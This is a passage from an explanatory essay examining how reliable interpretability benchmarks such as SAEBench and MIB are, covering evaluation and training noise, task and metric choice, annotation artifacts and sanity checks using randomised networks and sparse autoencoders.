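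The 23% is not typical of TPP on every SAE. Chanin repeated the exercise on three other published SAEs and says that the standard deviations vary by up to about a factor of two, but those for TPP vary much more. With 50 latents removed, the standard deviation was 0.025 on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, 0.006 on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and 0.003 on one for Llama-3.1-8B. On the Llama SAE, the threshold would be roughly a quarter of the score. Each standard deviation is also uncertain because it comes from only five runs. Chanin calculates that the true value could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The thresholds are therefore better used as rough guides than as strict cutoffs.

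The percentages also make some metrics look less noisy than they are. Automated interpretability varies by only 0.5%, but its scores start from a floor of about 0.71. The SAE's 0.839 is about 0.125 above that floor, and the threshold of 0.016 is about an eighth of that gap. RAVEL's final score has little noise for a different reason. It averages a cause score and an isolation score, which have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the average has a standard deviation of only 0.001 because the two scores must move in opposite directions. Presumably the trained mask copies more of the representation in some runs than in others. When it copies more, the intended fact changes more often, which raises the cause score, but so do the related facts, which lowers the isolation score. If a developer reports only the cause score, this noise doesn't cancel, and the standard deviation is 0.019.

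With one latent, the standard deviation of sae-probes is roughly a ninth of that of ordinary k-sparse probing. Most of this reduction seems to come from using 113 datasets instead of five, which would cut the noise by a factor of nearly five if each dataset varied independently. The more careful way of fitting the probe may account for the rest.

Even a developer who applies the thresholds will see some false winners. SAEBench compares seven architectures, which makes 21 pairs on every metric. If all seven were equally good, about one pair per metric would still differ by more than the 95% threshold.

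The remedy is to average several runs. Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3 s with three runs of each SAE and about 1.5 s with five. (The paper prints 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which do not follow from its formula.) Five runs would lower the threshold for TPP with 50 latents from 0.083 to about 0.03. All the repeated evaluations, on four SAEs, took only about 40 hours on one data-centre graphics chip, an H100, plus about $30 for the language model that writes and tests the descriptions.

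### Why fixing the seed does not help

A benchmark can hide this noise by fixing the random seed. Everyone who evaluates the same SAE then gets the same score, which helps catch software errors. But if that seed happens to favour one SAE over another, it will do so in every run, and researchers won't see any variation in the scores that might reveal the bias.

Chanin compared his averages with the scores that SAEBench had published for the smaller Gemma Scope SAE. Most agreed closely, but for SCR with 500 latents removed, the published score was 0.344 and the average of his five runs was 0.302. The gap is only slightly more than one standard deviation, so it could easily be chance. Still, a developer who compares a new SAE with the published number has to beat a score that happened to come out above the old SAE's average.

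The automated interpretability metric normally samples 1,000 latents at random. Chanin also tried using the same 1,000 latents in every run. On the larger Gemma Scope SAE, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, and the remaining variation comes from the language model's descriptions and predictions. On the other three SAEs, the standard deviation hardly changed. Fixing the latents makes one SAE's score more repeatable, but it doesn't make two SAEs easier to compare, because latent 500 in one dictionary has no counterpart in another. He suggests looking for a reproducible way to choose latents that carries over from one training run to the next.

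### Noise from training

Repeated evaluation can show that one particular SAE scores higher than another. To show that one way of training SAEs is better than another, which is what papers usually claim, researchers also have to repeat the training runs. Changing only the seed can produce a very different SAE, and Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that SAEs differing only in seed share only about 30% of their features.

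Chanin's second panel tests whether SAEBench can detect the kind of small change that developers often make. It consists of Matryoshka SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The training program drew new sizes for the nested groups at random at every step, and the variants differed only in whether it drew one, two, three or four sizes. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, for a total of twelve runs of 300 million tokens each, and scored every SAE at regular points during training.

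He then split the variation in each metric into three parts: differences between the variants' averages, differences between seeds of the same variant, and movement between checkpoints within a run. The share that belongs to the variants is:

variant share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

Even pure noise gives a share above zero, because the averages of random numbers differ a little. Chanin therefore simulated 5,000 panels of random numbers and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a share above 0.20. He took a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric could distinguish the variants.

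Only seven of 34 metrics passed, and both counts include closely related metrics. The 34 include some metrics at several settings, such as TPP with seven different numbers of latents removed. Of the seven that passed, three measure reconstruction (squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity), and a fourth is the fraction of latents that ever activate. The other three are sae-probes with one latent (0.27), sae-probes with five latents (0.25) and RAVEL's final score (0.25). For k-sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%.

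On nine metrics, including SCR with 10 latents removed, TPP with 10 or 20, and k-sparse probing with one latent, each of the three seeds had a different best variant. A developer who had trained each variant once would have found a clear winner on any of these metrics, and a different winner with another seed. This illustrates the problem but adds little evidence. If the winners were random, all three would differ with a 24 in 64 chance, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. Chanin reports the result in the main text but gives this caveat only in an appendix. Another nine metrics had the same winner for all three seeds, which is more informative because chance would produce only about two. Most of these nine were basic measures such as squared error.

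The panel cannot show whether the metrics failed. The four variants may be equally good at separating concepts, in which case a metric that doesn't distinguish them is correct. They do differ in reconstruction, where their order was the same for every seed, but reconstruction is a different quality. The calculation also somewhat penalizes metrics that improve steadily during training, because it counts the improvement as movement between checkpoints. Whichever explanation is right, if a paper trained each variant once and announced the highest scorer, the winner would be decided by luck. Chanin argues that progress on SAEs depends on adding up small improvements of this kind.

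### Differences that survive

The other panel contains four SAEs that Chanin deliberately made different. Two are BatchTopK and two are Matryoshka, with either 50 or 100 latents active on average. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and scored it at 28 checkpoints. For each metric, he divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the jitter between one SAE's checkpoints, after removing the overall trend. At a ratio of 1, the SAEs differ by no more than the jitter, so picking the best one from a single checkpoint is close to guessing.

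The ratio was 14.2 for squared reconstruction error, far higher than for any other kind of metric. It was 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for k-sparse probing, and 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with up to 20 latents removed. For automated interpretability it was only 1.8. Scores on that metric had seemed to vary little in the repeated evaluations, but low noise is of little use when the SAEs also get nearly the same score. SCR is noisier but shows larger differences, though its scores for some SAEs fall as training goes on, which raises doubts about what the differences mean.

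Several metrics can therefore separate SAEs that differ a lot. It is less certain that they separate architectures, because half of the contrast in this panel is between 50 and 100 active latents, and many SAEBench scores depend on sparsity. Chanin also trained each SAE only once, citing the large differences and the roughly 12 hours each run took on an H100.

SAEBench's main result holds up fairly well against the noise. Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40% on SCR. On the larger Gemma Scope SAE, SCR with 20 latents removed has a mean of 0.263 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so the minimum reliable difference is about 12% of the score. Reseeding the evaluation is very unlikely to produce a 30% lead. A single lucky training run is also an unlikely explanation, because the designers trained SAEs at six sparsities for each dictionary size.

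The prediction that most gaps lie within the noise is too broad for SAEBench. It holds for comparisons between close variants but not for the largest differences between designs. If the metric is sae-probes or RAVEL's final score and the gap exceeds about 0.01, a developer needs only one evaluation of each SAE to determine which scored higher. A claim about how to train SAEs needs more training runs. Three seeds for each of the 200-odd SAEs in the original comparison would have required training more than 600.

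### MIB's small test sets

Readers can do less of this checking with MIB's results. Mueller and colleagues averaged the scores of their random control circuits over three seeds, but in their main results they reported a single number without an interval for each real method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark later that year, in which the organisers scored ten methods from four teams on the private test sets. They also reported a single number without an interval for each method.

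Without repeated runs, the sizes of those test sets still give some idea of the noise. The sets for indirect object identification and for arithmetic have 1,000 items each, but the simple multiple-choice set has only 50. One result on it concerns the variable that holds the answer in Llama-3.1-8B. DAS, the strongest baseline, had an accuracy of 94%, and a submitted variant with a non-linear featurizer had 95%. For a single accuracy of 94% on 50 items, the standard error is:

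√(0.94 × 0.06 / 50) ≈ 0.034

That is 3.4 points, more than three times the lead. One item is worth two points, so the lead amounts to half a question.

This calculation is rough. The two methods faced the same questions, so what matters is how often they disagreed, and the standard error of the difference may be smaller than two separate tests would suggest. But the test is so small that even if every disagreement favoured the same method, it would take six of them, or 12 points, to reach the usual 5% significance level (five would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.06). The published scores are also averages over the model's layers and over several sets of counterfactual inputs, which reduces some of the noise but adds no new questions. However, MIB discards items that the language model gets wrong, which increases the noise. Llama-3.1-8B answered 92% of the public multiple-choice questions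 correctly, so a private set of similar difficulty would leave about 46 items, or fewer once the counterfactual versions are checked as well.

The non-linear method also beat DAS in the remaining multiple-choice comparisons, by four points on the other variable in Llama-3.1-8B and by three points on both variables in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Four small leads in the same direction are more convincing than one, but all four depend on the same few questions.

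The gains on RAVEL are too large to be sampling error. Its test set has 1,000 items, so by the same arithmetic, sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference above about four points. A simpler version of the featurizer raised accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. Arad and colleagues call the gains over DAS significant across tasks and models, which is fair for RAVEL but not for the one-point lead in multiple choice.

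### Unstable circuits

A circuit's score can also vary because the method finds a different circuit when it is run on different examples. In MIB's original comparison, the best method overall was a form of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates how much each connection in the network contributes to the right answer. Measuring this exactly would mean replacing each connection's signal with its counterfactual value, one connection at a time, which takes far too long in a large model. Edge attribution patching instead multiplies the change in the signal by a slope, which is how steeply the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change at that point. EAP-IG estimates the slope better by averaging it over several steps between the original input and the counterfactual one.

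Nikankin and colleagues (2025), one of the teams in the competition, noticed that these estimates vary between samples of the same task's data. Some connections changed sign, appearing to help the right answer in one sample and hurt it in another. This matters for the ranking because a circuit built for a high CPR includes the connections with the largest positive scores. Whether it includes a connection with an unstable sign may therefore depend on which examples the developer used.

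The team recalculated the scores on repeated resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose scores were inconsistent in sign. This step and two other changes to how the team selected connections produced some of the best CMD scores in the competition. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent connections makes a circuit behave more like the whole model. If they are right, noise was making the earlier methods less accurate as well as hard to compare.

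But the resampling took place inside the method, and the leaderboard still shows one score for the result. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, eight methods have a CMD of either 0.02 or 0.03, and the table doesn't show whether that difference would hold on another sample of data. Larger gaps can be just as hard to interpret. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, the team's method scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 of a standard EAP-IG baseline. The training set for that task has 110 examples, and without a second run we can't tell whether the method fails there or got an unlucky sample.

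## Does the choice of tasks and metrics decide which method wins?

A method can lead under every random seed, and its lead can still depend on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. Machine-learning researchers tested this on their own benchmarks several years before SAEBench and MIB existed.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method can look superior for many reasons besides being better. They focused on task selection and tested its effect by ranking the same models on different parts of existing benchmarks.

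SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, has eight tasks. Dehghani and colleagues averaged the scores of more than 55 models over different subsets of these tasks and ranked the models again for each subset. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three.

The second number is less worrying than it sounds, because most of the models were variants of one architecture. Small differences in score were probably enough to reorder them, and the count doesn't separate the effect of the tasks from noise. Only six of more than 55 models ever came first, so the choice of tasks on SuperGLUE seems to have decided only which of a few strong models won.

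The other three benchmarks gave similar results. To compare two rankings, the paper uses Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

VTAB, a computer-vision benchmark, has 19 tasks in three categories: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and tasks about the structure of a scene, such as counting objects. Among 32 models, each category had a different winner. The rank correlation between a single task and the overall benchmark averaged about 0.60, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. This means that roughly 80% of pairs of models were in the same order. For some tasks the correlation was negative.

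On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the overall winner came first on none of the five tasks in the paper's table. Leaving out one task changed the winner in two of the four cases listed there. On 46 Atari games from RL Unplugged, a benchmark for systems that learn from recorded play, the ranking on a single game had an average correlation of 0.49 with the overall ranking. The overall ranking also depended on whether scores were combined by mean or median, because a few games with very high scores dominate the mean. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, since one game is unlikely to reproduce a ranking over 46. The changes of winner on Long Range Arena are more troubling, because most of the benchmark stayed the same.

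Dehghani and colleagues also blame the research community. Reviewers ask why a paper left out the usual dataset, so authors learn to include it whether or not it suits their method. Among papers on improving pretrained language models, the team found that all those with more than 500 citations used GLUE. Seven of GLUE's tasks involve judging how two pieces of text relate to each other. This suits transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because they can compare the words of both texts directly. Other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged other architectures. Once one kind of model is winning, more people work on it and tune it, which increases its lead.

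This part of the argument is plausible but harder to test, because nobody can rerun the field with different tasks. The citation check is also somewhat circular, because papers with 500 citations succeeded in a community that used GLUE, so they aren't evidence of what happened to papers that avoided GLUE.

### How many datasets a ranking needs

If a few tasks can produce the wrong ranking, a natural remedy is to add more. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, measured how many are needed, using three collections of published results: 35 methods on 112 time-series datasets, 31 text-embedding models on 57 language tasks, and nine recommender systems on 30 datasets. They treated the ranking on each full collection as correct and checked how closely a small selection of datasets reproduced it. To see how much the result depended on which datasets were available, they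 repeated this 200 times, each time selecting from a random 80% of the datasets.

Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings of n models, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Like Kendall's version, it runs from −1 to 1. The target was 0.90. Among the selection methods that reached it on average, the typical one needed about five datasets for time series, five or six for language tasks and 15 for recommender systems. To reach the target even at the unfavourable end of the 95% interval, the typical method needed 11 datasets for time series and 12 for language tasks. For recommender systems, no method did so with 20 or fewer datasets.

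A high correlation doesn't guarantee the right winner either. On the language tasks, one of the best selection methods had an average Spearman correlation of about 0.96 over benchmarks of 2 to 20 tasks. But its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right model comes first and ½ when it comes second, averaged only about 0.44. Random selection did slightly worse on the overall order (0.93) but considerably better at finding the winner (0.64). A small benchmark may therefore separate strong methods from weak ones but still be a poor way to choose the best one.

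These thresholds vary too much between fields to apply directly to interpretability. Still, MIB's circuit track has four tasks, SAEBench's standard probing metric uses five datasets, and its SCR and TPP metrics use two each. All of these counts are at or below the typical method's threshold in whichever of the three fields had the lowest.

### Different metrics, different SAEs

SAEBench has no overall score, and different SAE designs lead on different metrics. Karvonen and colleagues found that when L0 (the average number of active latents) was below 100, BatchTopK SAEs were best at preserving the model's predictions, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth of seven on this traditional measure, but at L0 values of 40 to 200 they led on five others: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Above 200, they often lost that advantage.

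A paper that reported only sparse probing with a single latent could truthfully claim that ReLU SAEs achieve the SOTA, even though they were worst at preserving predictions and every other design beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Over the whole range of sparsities, ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing score. However, that L0 is outside the range where researchers usually look for readable latents, and scores on the metric lie close together.

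Which method wins also depends on sparsity and dictionary size. SAEs with L0 values above 400 do better on TPP and RAVEL, but not on SCR, even though SCR resembles TPP in design. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved. SCR and absorption scores got worse for most SAE designs, though SCR generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs. A comparison only at 4,000 latents would have shown a smaller advantage for Matryoshka SAEs.

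The language model matters too, since Matryoshka SAEs lost their lead on SCR when the model was Pythia-160M. The methods ranked similarly on reconstruction in both models, but the patterns differed substantially on metrics that depend on labelled concepts. Karvonen and colleagues responded by basing their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, which is closer to the models people use. Their explanation, that Pythia is too small for the test, is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results. If it is right, Matryoshka SAEs should also lead on SCR in other models at least as large as Gemma-2-2B.

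Chanin's audit compared a panel of very different SAEs with a panel of close variants and measured how much the metrics disagreed. He left out metrics on which the SAEs differed by less than the jitter between checkpoints. For the very different SAEs, the correlation between two metrics' rankings averaged 0.44. If one metric ranks four SAEs A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, A, B, D, their Spearman correlation is 0.4, even though they pick different winners. Metrics with an average correlation of 0.44 could therefore often disagree about the winner.

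For the close variants, the average correlation was 0.08, so one metric's ranking of them barely predicted another's. Even two settings of the same metric, sparse probing with one latent and with ten, had a correlation of −0.4. The variants are probably nearly equal, so each metric mostly ranks noise and the expected correlation is about zero. This seems more likely than a difference between goals that users care about. The 0.44 is better evidence that the metrics disagree, because those SAEs do differ, although there are only four of them.

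### A reversal in MIB

MIB's results contain a reversal, which anyone can check by hand, between two versions of EAP-IG. The versions differ in where they take the steps between the original and the counterfactual input. EAP-IG-inputs takes them only at the embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, and lets the network compute everything after that. EAP-IG-activations repeats the procedure at every layer, which takes much longer.

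The table shows averages of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report for the two versions. Lower scores are better, and each "result" is one task paired with one language model.

| Results averaged | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (2 results) | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Gemma-2-2B (3 results) | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (5 results) | 0.096 | 0.162 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without ARC (3 results) | 0.050 | 0.047 |
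| All models (11 results) | 0.068 | 0.095 |

Someone who studied only Qwen would choose EAP-IG-activations over EAP-IG-inputs, but on Llama alone the choice would be reversed. The reversal comes entirely from the ARC science questions. On Llama, EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.11 on the easier set and 0.22 on the harder one, while EAP-IG-activations did worse, with 0.30 and 0.37. ARC alone doesn't explain this, because both methods scored 0.04 on the easier questions with Gemma. EAP-IG-activations has trouble with the combination of Llama and ARC, and the reason isn't clear from the published scores.

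Qwen has no ARC result because it got 73% of the easier questions right, which is below the cutoff. According to Arad and colleagues, the benchmark concentrates on combinations of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. A cutoff of 70% would have given Qwen a third result, which might have widened or reversed EAP-IG-activations' lead.

Which method wins also depends on how the results are combined. EAP-IG-inputs has the better mean over all 11 results, but EAP-IG-activations beats it on four, loses on three and ties on four. EAP-IG-activations also does better on the model that was built to contain a known circuit, where it ranks the true connections with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.71. MIB's website recalculates its averages when a visitor filters the table by task or model, so a visitor can produce either ranking in a few clicks.

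One side of the reversal has stronger evidence than the other. EAP-IG-activations leads on Qwen by only 0.02, and much of that lead comes from a test of 50 multiple-choice questions. The gaps on ARC are 0.19 and 0.15, on tests of 1,188 and 586 questions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were sampled. EAP-IG-inputs remains the safer choice overall, and Mueller and colleagues found that it also had the best average on CPR.

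Changing the metric from CMD to CPR can matter more than changing the task. On multiple choice in Llama, NAP-IG, a related method that scores individual neurons instead of connections, has the best CPR, at 1.87 compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. But EAP-IG-inputs does better on CMD, where zero is ideal, scoring 0.14 compared with 0.33 for NAP-IG.

The 2025 shared task had the same split. Arad and colleagues judged the entry by Nikankin and colleagues especially strong on CMD, and gave first place on CPR to Hybrid-Ens, which averages the importance scores of four methods. They concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method appeared to depend on the metric. The order on CMD, where lower is better, also depends on how the results are combined. Of the three results that both methods report, the entry by Nikankin and colleagues is better on two by 0.01 each, but Hybrid-Ens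 is better on the third by 0.04 and so has the better average. Without repeated runs, none of these differences is certain.

MIB's other track reports both a method's average score across the model's layers and its score at the best layer, and these can also rank methods differently. For locating the answer to the easier ARC questions in Gemma, DAS averages 88% and reaches 94% at its best layer. Copying the entire activation, without isolating anything, averages only 63% but reaches 100% at its best layer. The average is clearly the more sensible summary here, because a single layer where indiscriminate copying happens to work raises it only slightly.

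### Choosing a whole suite

Researchers can also choose between suites, and their choice can give readers a very different impression of SAEs. SAEBench ranks SAEs only against other SAEs, so an SAE always comes first, while MIB also includes other featurizers. Both suites use RAVEL and Gemma-2-2B. On SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs lead on RAVEL. On MIB, latents from published SAEs did no better on RAVEL than ordinary neurons. The latents scored 64% for a city's continent, 49% for its country and 53% for its language, while neurons scored 66%, 53% and 54%. These results don't contradict each other, because MIB didn't test Matryoshka SAEs.

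SAEs do better on probing than on steering. Karvonen and colleagues report that every SAE they tested beat a probe on the same number of ordinary neurons. But simpler methods beat SAEs on AxBench, which tests whether a method can steer a model's output. CE-Bench looks at how an SAE's latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories. Each suite tests something a user might want, and someone who already knows how a method behaves can probably guess which suite will favour it.

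This is closer to what Dehghani and colleagues call "rigging the lottery" than to what they describe for GLUE. In fields without an agreed benchmark, such as recommender systems, researchers have more freedom to fit the evaluation to the model. A single standard would remove that freedom but make one group's choice of tasks matter more. MIB's circuit scores, for example, depend on the difference between a right answer and a specific wrong one. There is no obvious way to use such scores to measure how well a method explains a model's planning of a long essay.

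SynthSAEBench trains SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features, which removes uncertainty about the right answers as a source of disagreement. One of its two main scores measures how closely the directions in an SAE's dictionary match the true ones. The other measures whether each latent is active at the same times as its feature. According to Chanin, these scores do not always peak at the same sparsity. When more latents are active, the directions may still match well while the timing gets worse. So metrics can disagree even when both are correct, because they measure different aspects of an SAE's performance.

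### When disagreement is useful

The best reply to the lottery argument is that if users have different goals, a benchmark that always produced the same ranking would leave out differences that matter to them. This is why Karvonen and colleagues report their metrics separately and Mueller and colleagues use both CPR and CMD.

The defence works when researchers name the goal before they see the scores. MIB does this for circuits, and its evaluators build the circuits differently for each goal, using the connections with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest effects in either direction for CMD. Someone who wants to understand a model's mistakes has a reason to use CMD whichever method wins. The defence also works for Matryoshka SAEs. Their nested groups encourage general latents to stay general, so the absorption metric was an obvious test of the design, and one it could have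 failed.

The defence fails when developers choose the metric after seeing the results. Suppose that seven SAE designs are equally good and that eight metrics rank them independently. The chance that a particular design comes first on at least one metric is:

1 − (6/7)⁸ ≈ 0.71

Its developers would then have about a 71% chance of being able to announce a SOTA result without having improved anything. Agreement between metrics lowers that chance, but Chanin found hardly any agreement for close variants. Being able to choose the sparsity, dictionary size or language model raises the chance. Reporting the scores separately doesn't prevent this, and it makes unfavourable scores easier to leave out.

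Naming a goal isn't enough if the difference between methods is only noise, because a ranking that changes with the next training run can't show which method suits anyone's needs. For differences that do repeat, developers can take a precaution that requires almost no effort. Before running the evaluation, they can write down which metric, range of sparsity and language model their claim depends on, and they can publish the remaining scores alongside it.

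## Can a method score well without the thing the benchmark is meant to measure?

A method can keep its lead across new seeds and new tasks even when the benchmark measures the wrong thing. NLP researchers found this problem in natural language inference, the kind of entailment task that GLUE includes. Each example in the task is a premise sentence followed by a hypothesis sentence.

### Half the question

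For SNLI and MultiNLI, the two best-known datasets for the task, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Given "A woman is playing a guitar on a stage", a worker might write "A person is making music" for entailment, "The woman wants to win a competition" for neutral and "Nobody is on the stage" for contradiction. A system should need both sentences to choose the label. But an easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and if many workers do so, a system can guess the label from the word "nobody" without using the premise.

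Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MultiNLI's correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have given about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently reached 69% on SNLI and found the same weakness in several other datasets. GLUE's designers had checked their diagnostic set for such artifacts, but MultiNLI, which contained them, was one of the nine tasks averaged into the leaderboard score.

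A hypothesis-only classifier proves that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees both sentences may not use it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a test set on which particular shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't entail it. The hypothesis-only experiment could not have revealed this shortcut, because it depends on both sentences. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest language models, were tested on pairs like this. When the right answer was "not entailed", their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have given 50%.

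The score that remains in a control is the real baseline, and a method deserves credit only for what it scores above that. HANS shows that controls expose only the shortcuts that still work once the target is removed.

### Random networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reported a similar problem in interpretability the same year. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Maps from some methods, such as simple gradients, changed as they should. But guided backpropagation, a popular method, produced much the same map as before. Its maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without any network.

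Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs. They used models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
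- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of an embedding each time a token appeared.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then judged whether marked tokens in a passage activated each one. On the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly closer between the trained and randomised models than between either and the control.

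A random network can produce readable latents because it does not destroy the information in its input. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions, and that a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. Then:

Wx = W(f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ) = f₁(Wd₁) + … + fₘ(Wdₘ)

The directions have changed, but the same few f's are nonzero, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, for which this equation doesn't hold exactly. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with such a step preserved the sparse structure and may have strengthened it, though they leave open which effect dominates in a language model. A random embedding also identifies its token as long as it stays the same each time the token occurs. Only the control that draws new noise at each occurrence removes that information.

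So a latent in a random network can be active on "Tuesday" and nothing else, and a high score for the description "the word Tuesday" is correct. The mistake is to treat the score as evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would reveal the difference. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy of the latent is:

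H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that is active only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy therefore separated the trained models from the random ones, which the standard score often failed to do. But entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness, because the noise control also had high entropy.

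The smallest models were an exception, with the randomised versions scoring noticeably worse than the trained ones. One earlier study found that automated interpretability distinguished trained one-layer language models from random ones well, and another found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because meaningful units such as words are already sparse in the input. They do not claim that SAEs learn no more from a trained model than from a random one.

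### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. They trained three constrained versions alongside each normal SAE. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine what activates each latent are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, training can move the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

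The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
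| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that scores on current metrics are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

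It is too strong to say that the baselines match the trained SAE, because no single baseline did as well throughout. The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL. In the paper's tests across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons show only that the test couldn't detect a difference. Of the ten remaining on RAVEL, six involve the soft-frozen decoder and four come from a later layer of Gemma, where even the trained SAE scored only 0.51, compared with 0.50 for doing nothing.

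The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within reach of one of its directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a close match but not a partial one. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. If it turns towards the feature as far as the limit allows, its cosine similarity with the feature becomes:

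√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

Two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a lot of learning. In favour of the paper's argument, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 when the limit was tightened to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31. But it fell to about 0.55 when the directions didn't move at all. Small learned changes to the directions seem to account for most of the performance.

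### What each control removes

Whether freezing a decoder is a fair control depends on whether the metric uses the decoder. Chanin checked this on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents. In one control, he shuffled the decoder's directions so that each latent had the wrong one. In the other, he replaced the whole SAE with random weights and set the threshold to keep the original L0. He ran each version with three seeds on a reduced benchmark, so the scores can be compared with one another but not with those in earlier tables.

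| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to the first three metrics because they depend only on when latents are active. An SAE can therefore score perfectly on them even if every decoder direction is wrong. A frozen decoder is also a weak control for probing or automated interpretability, since the encoder can still learn. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it scored lower on single-latent probing, at 0.64 against 0.72. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability.

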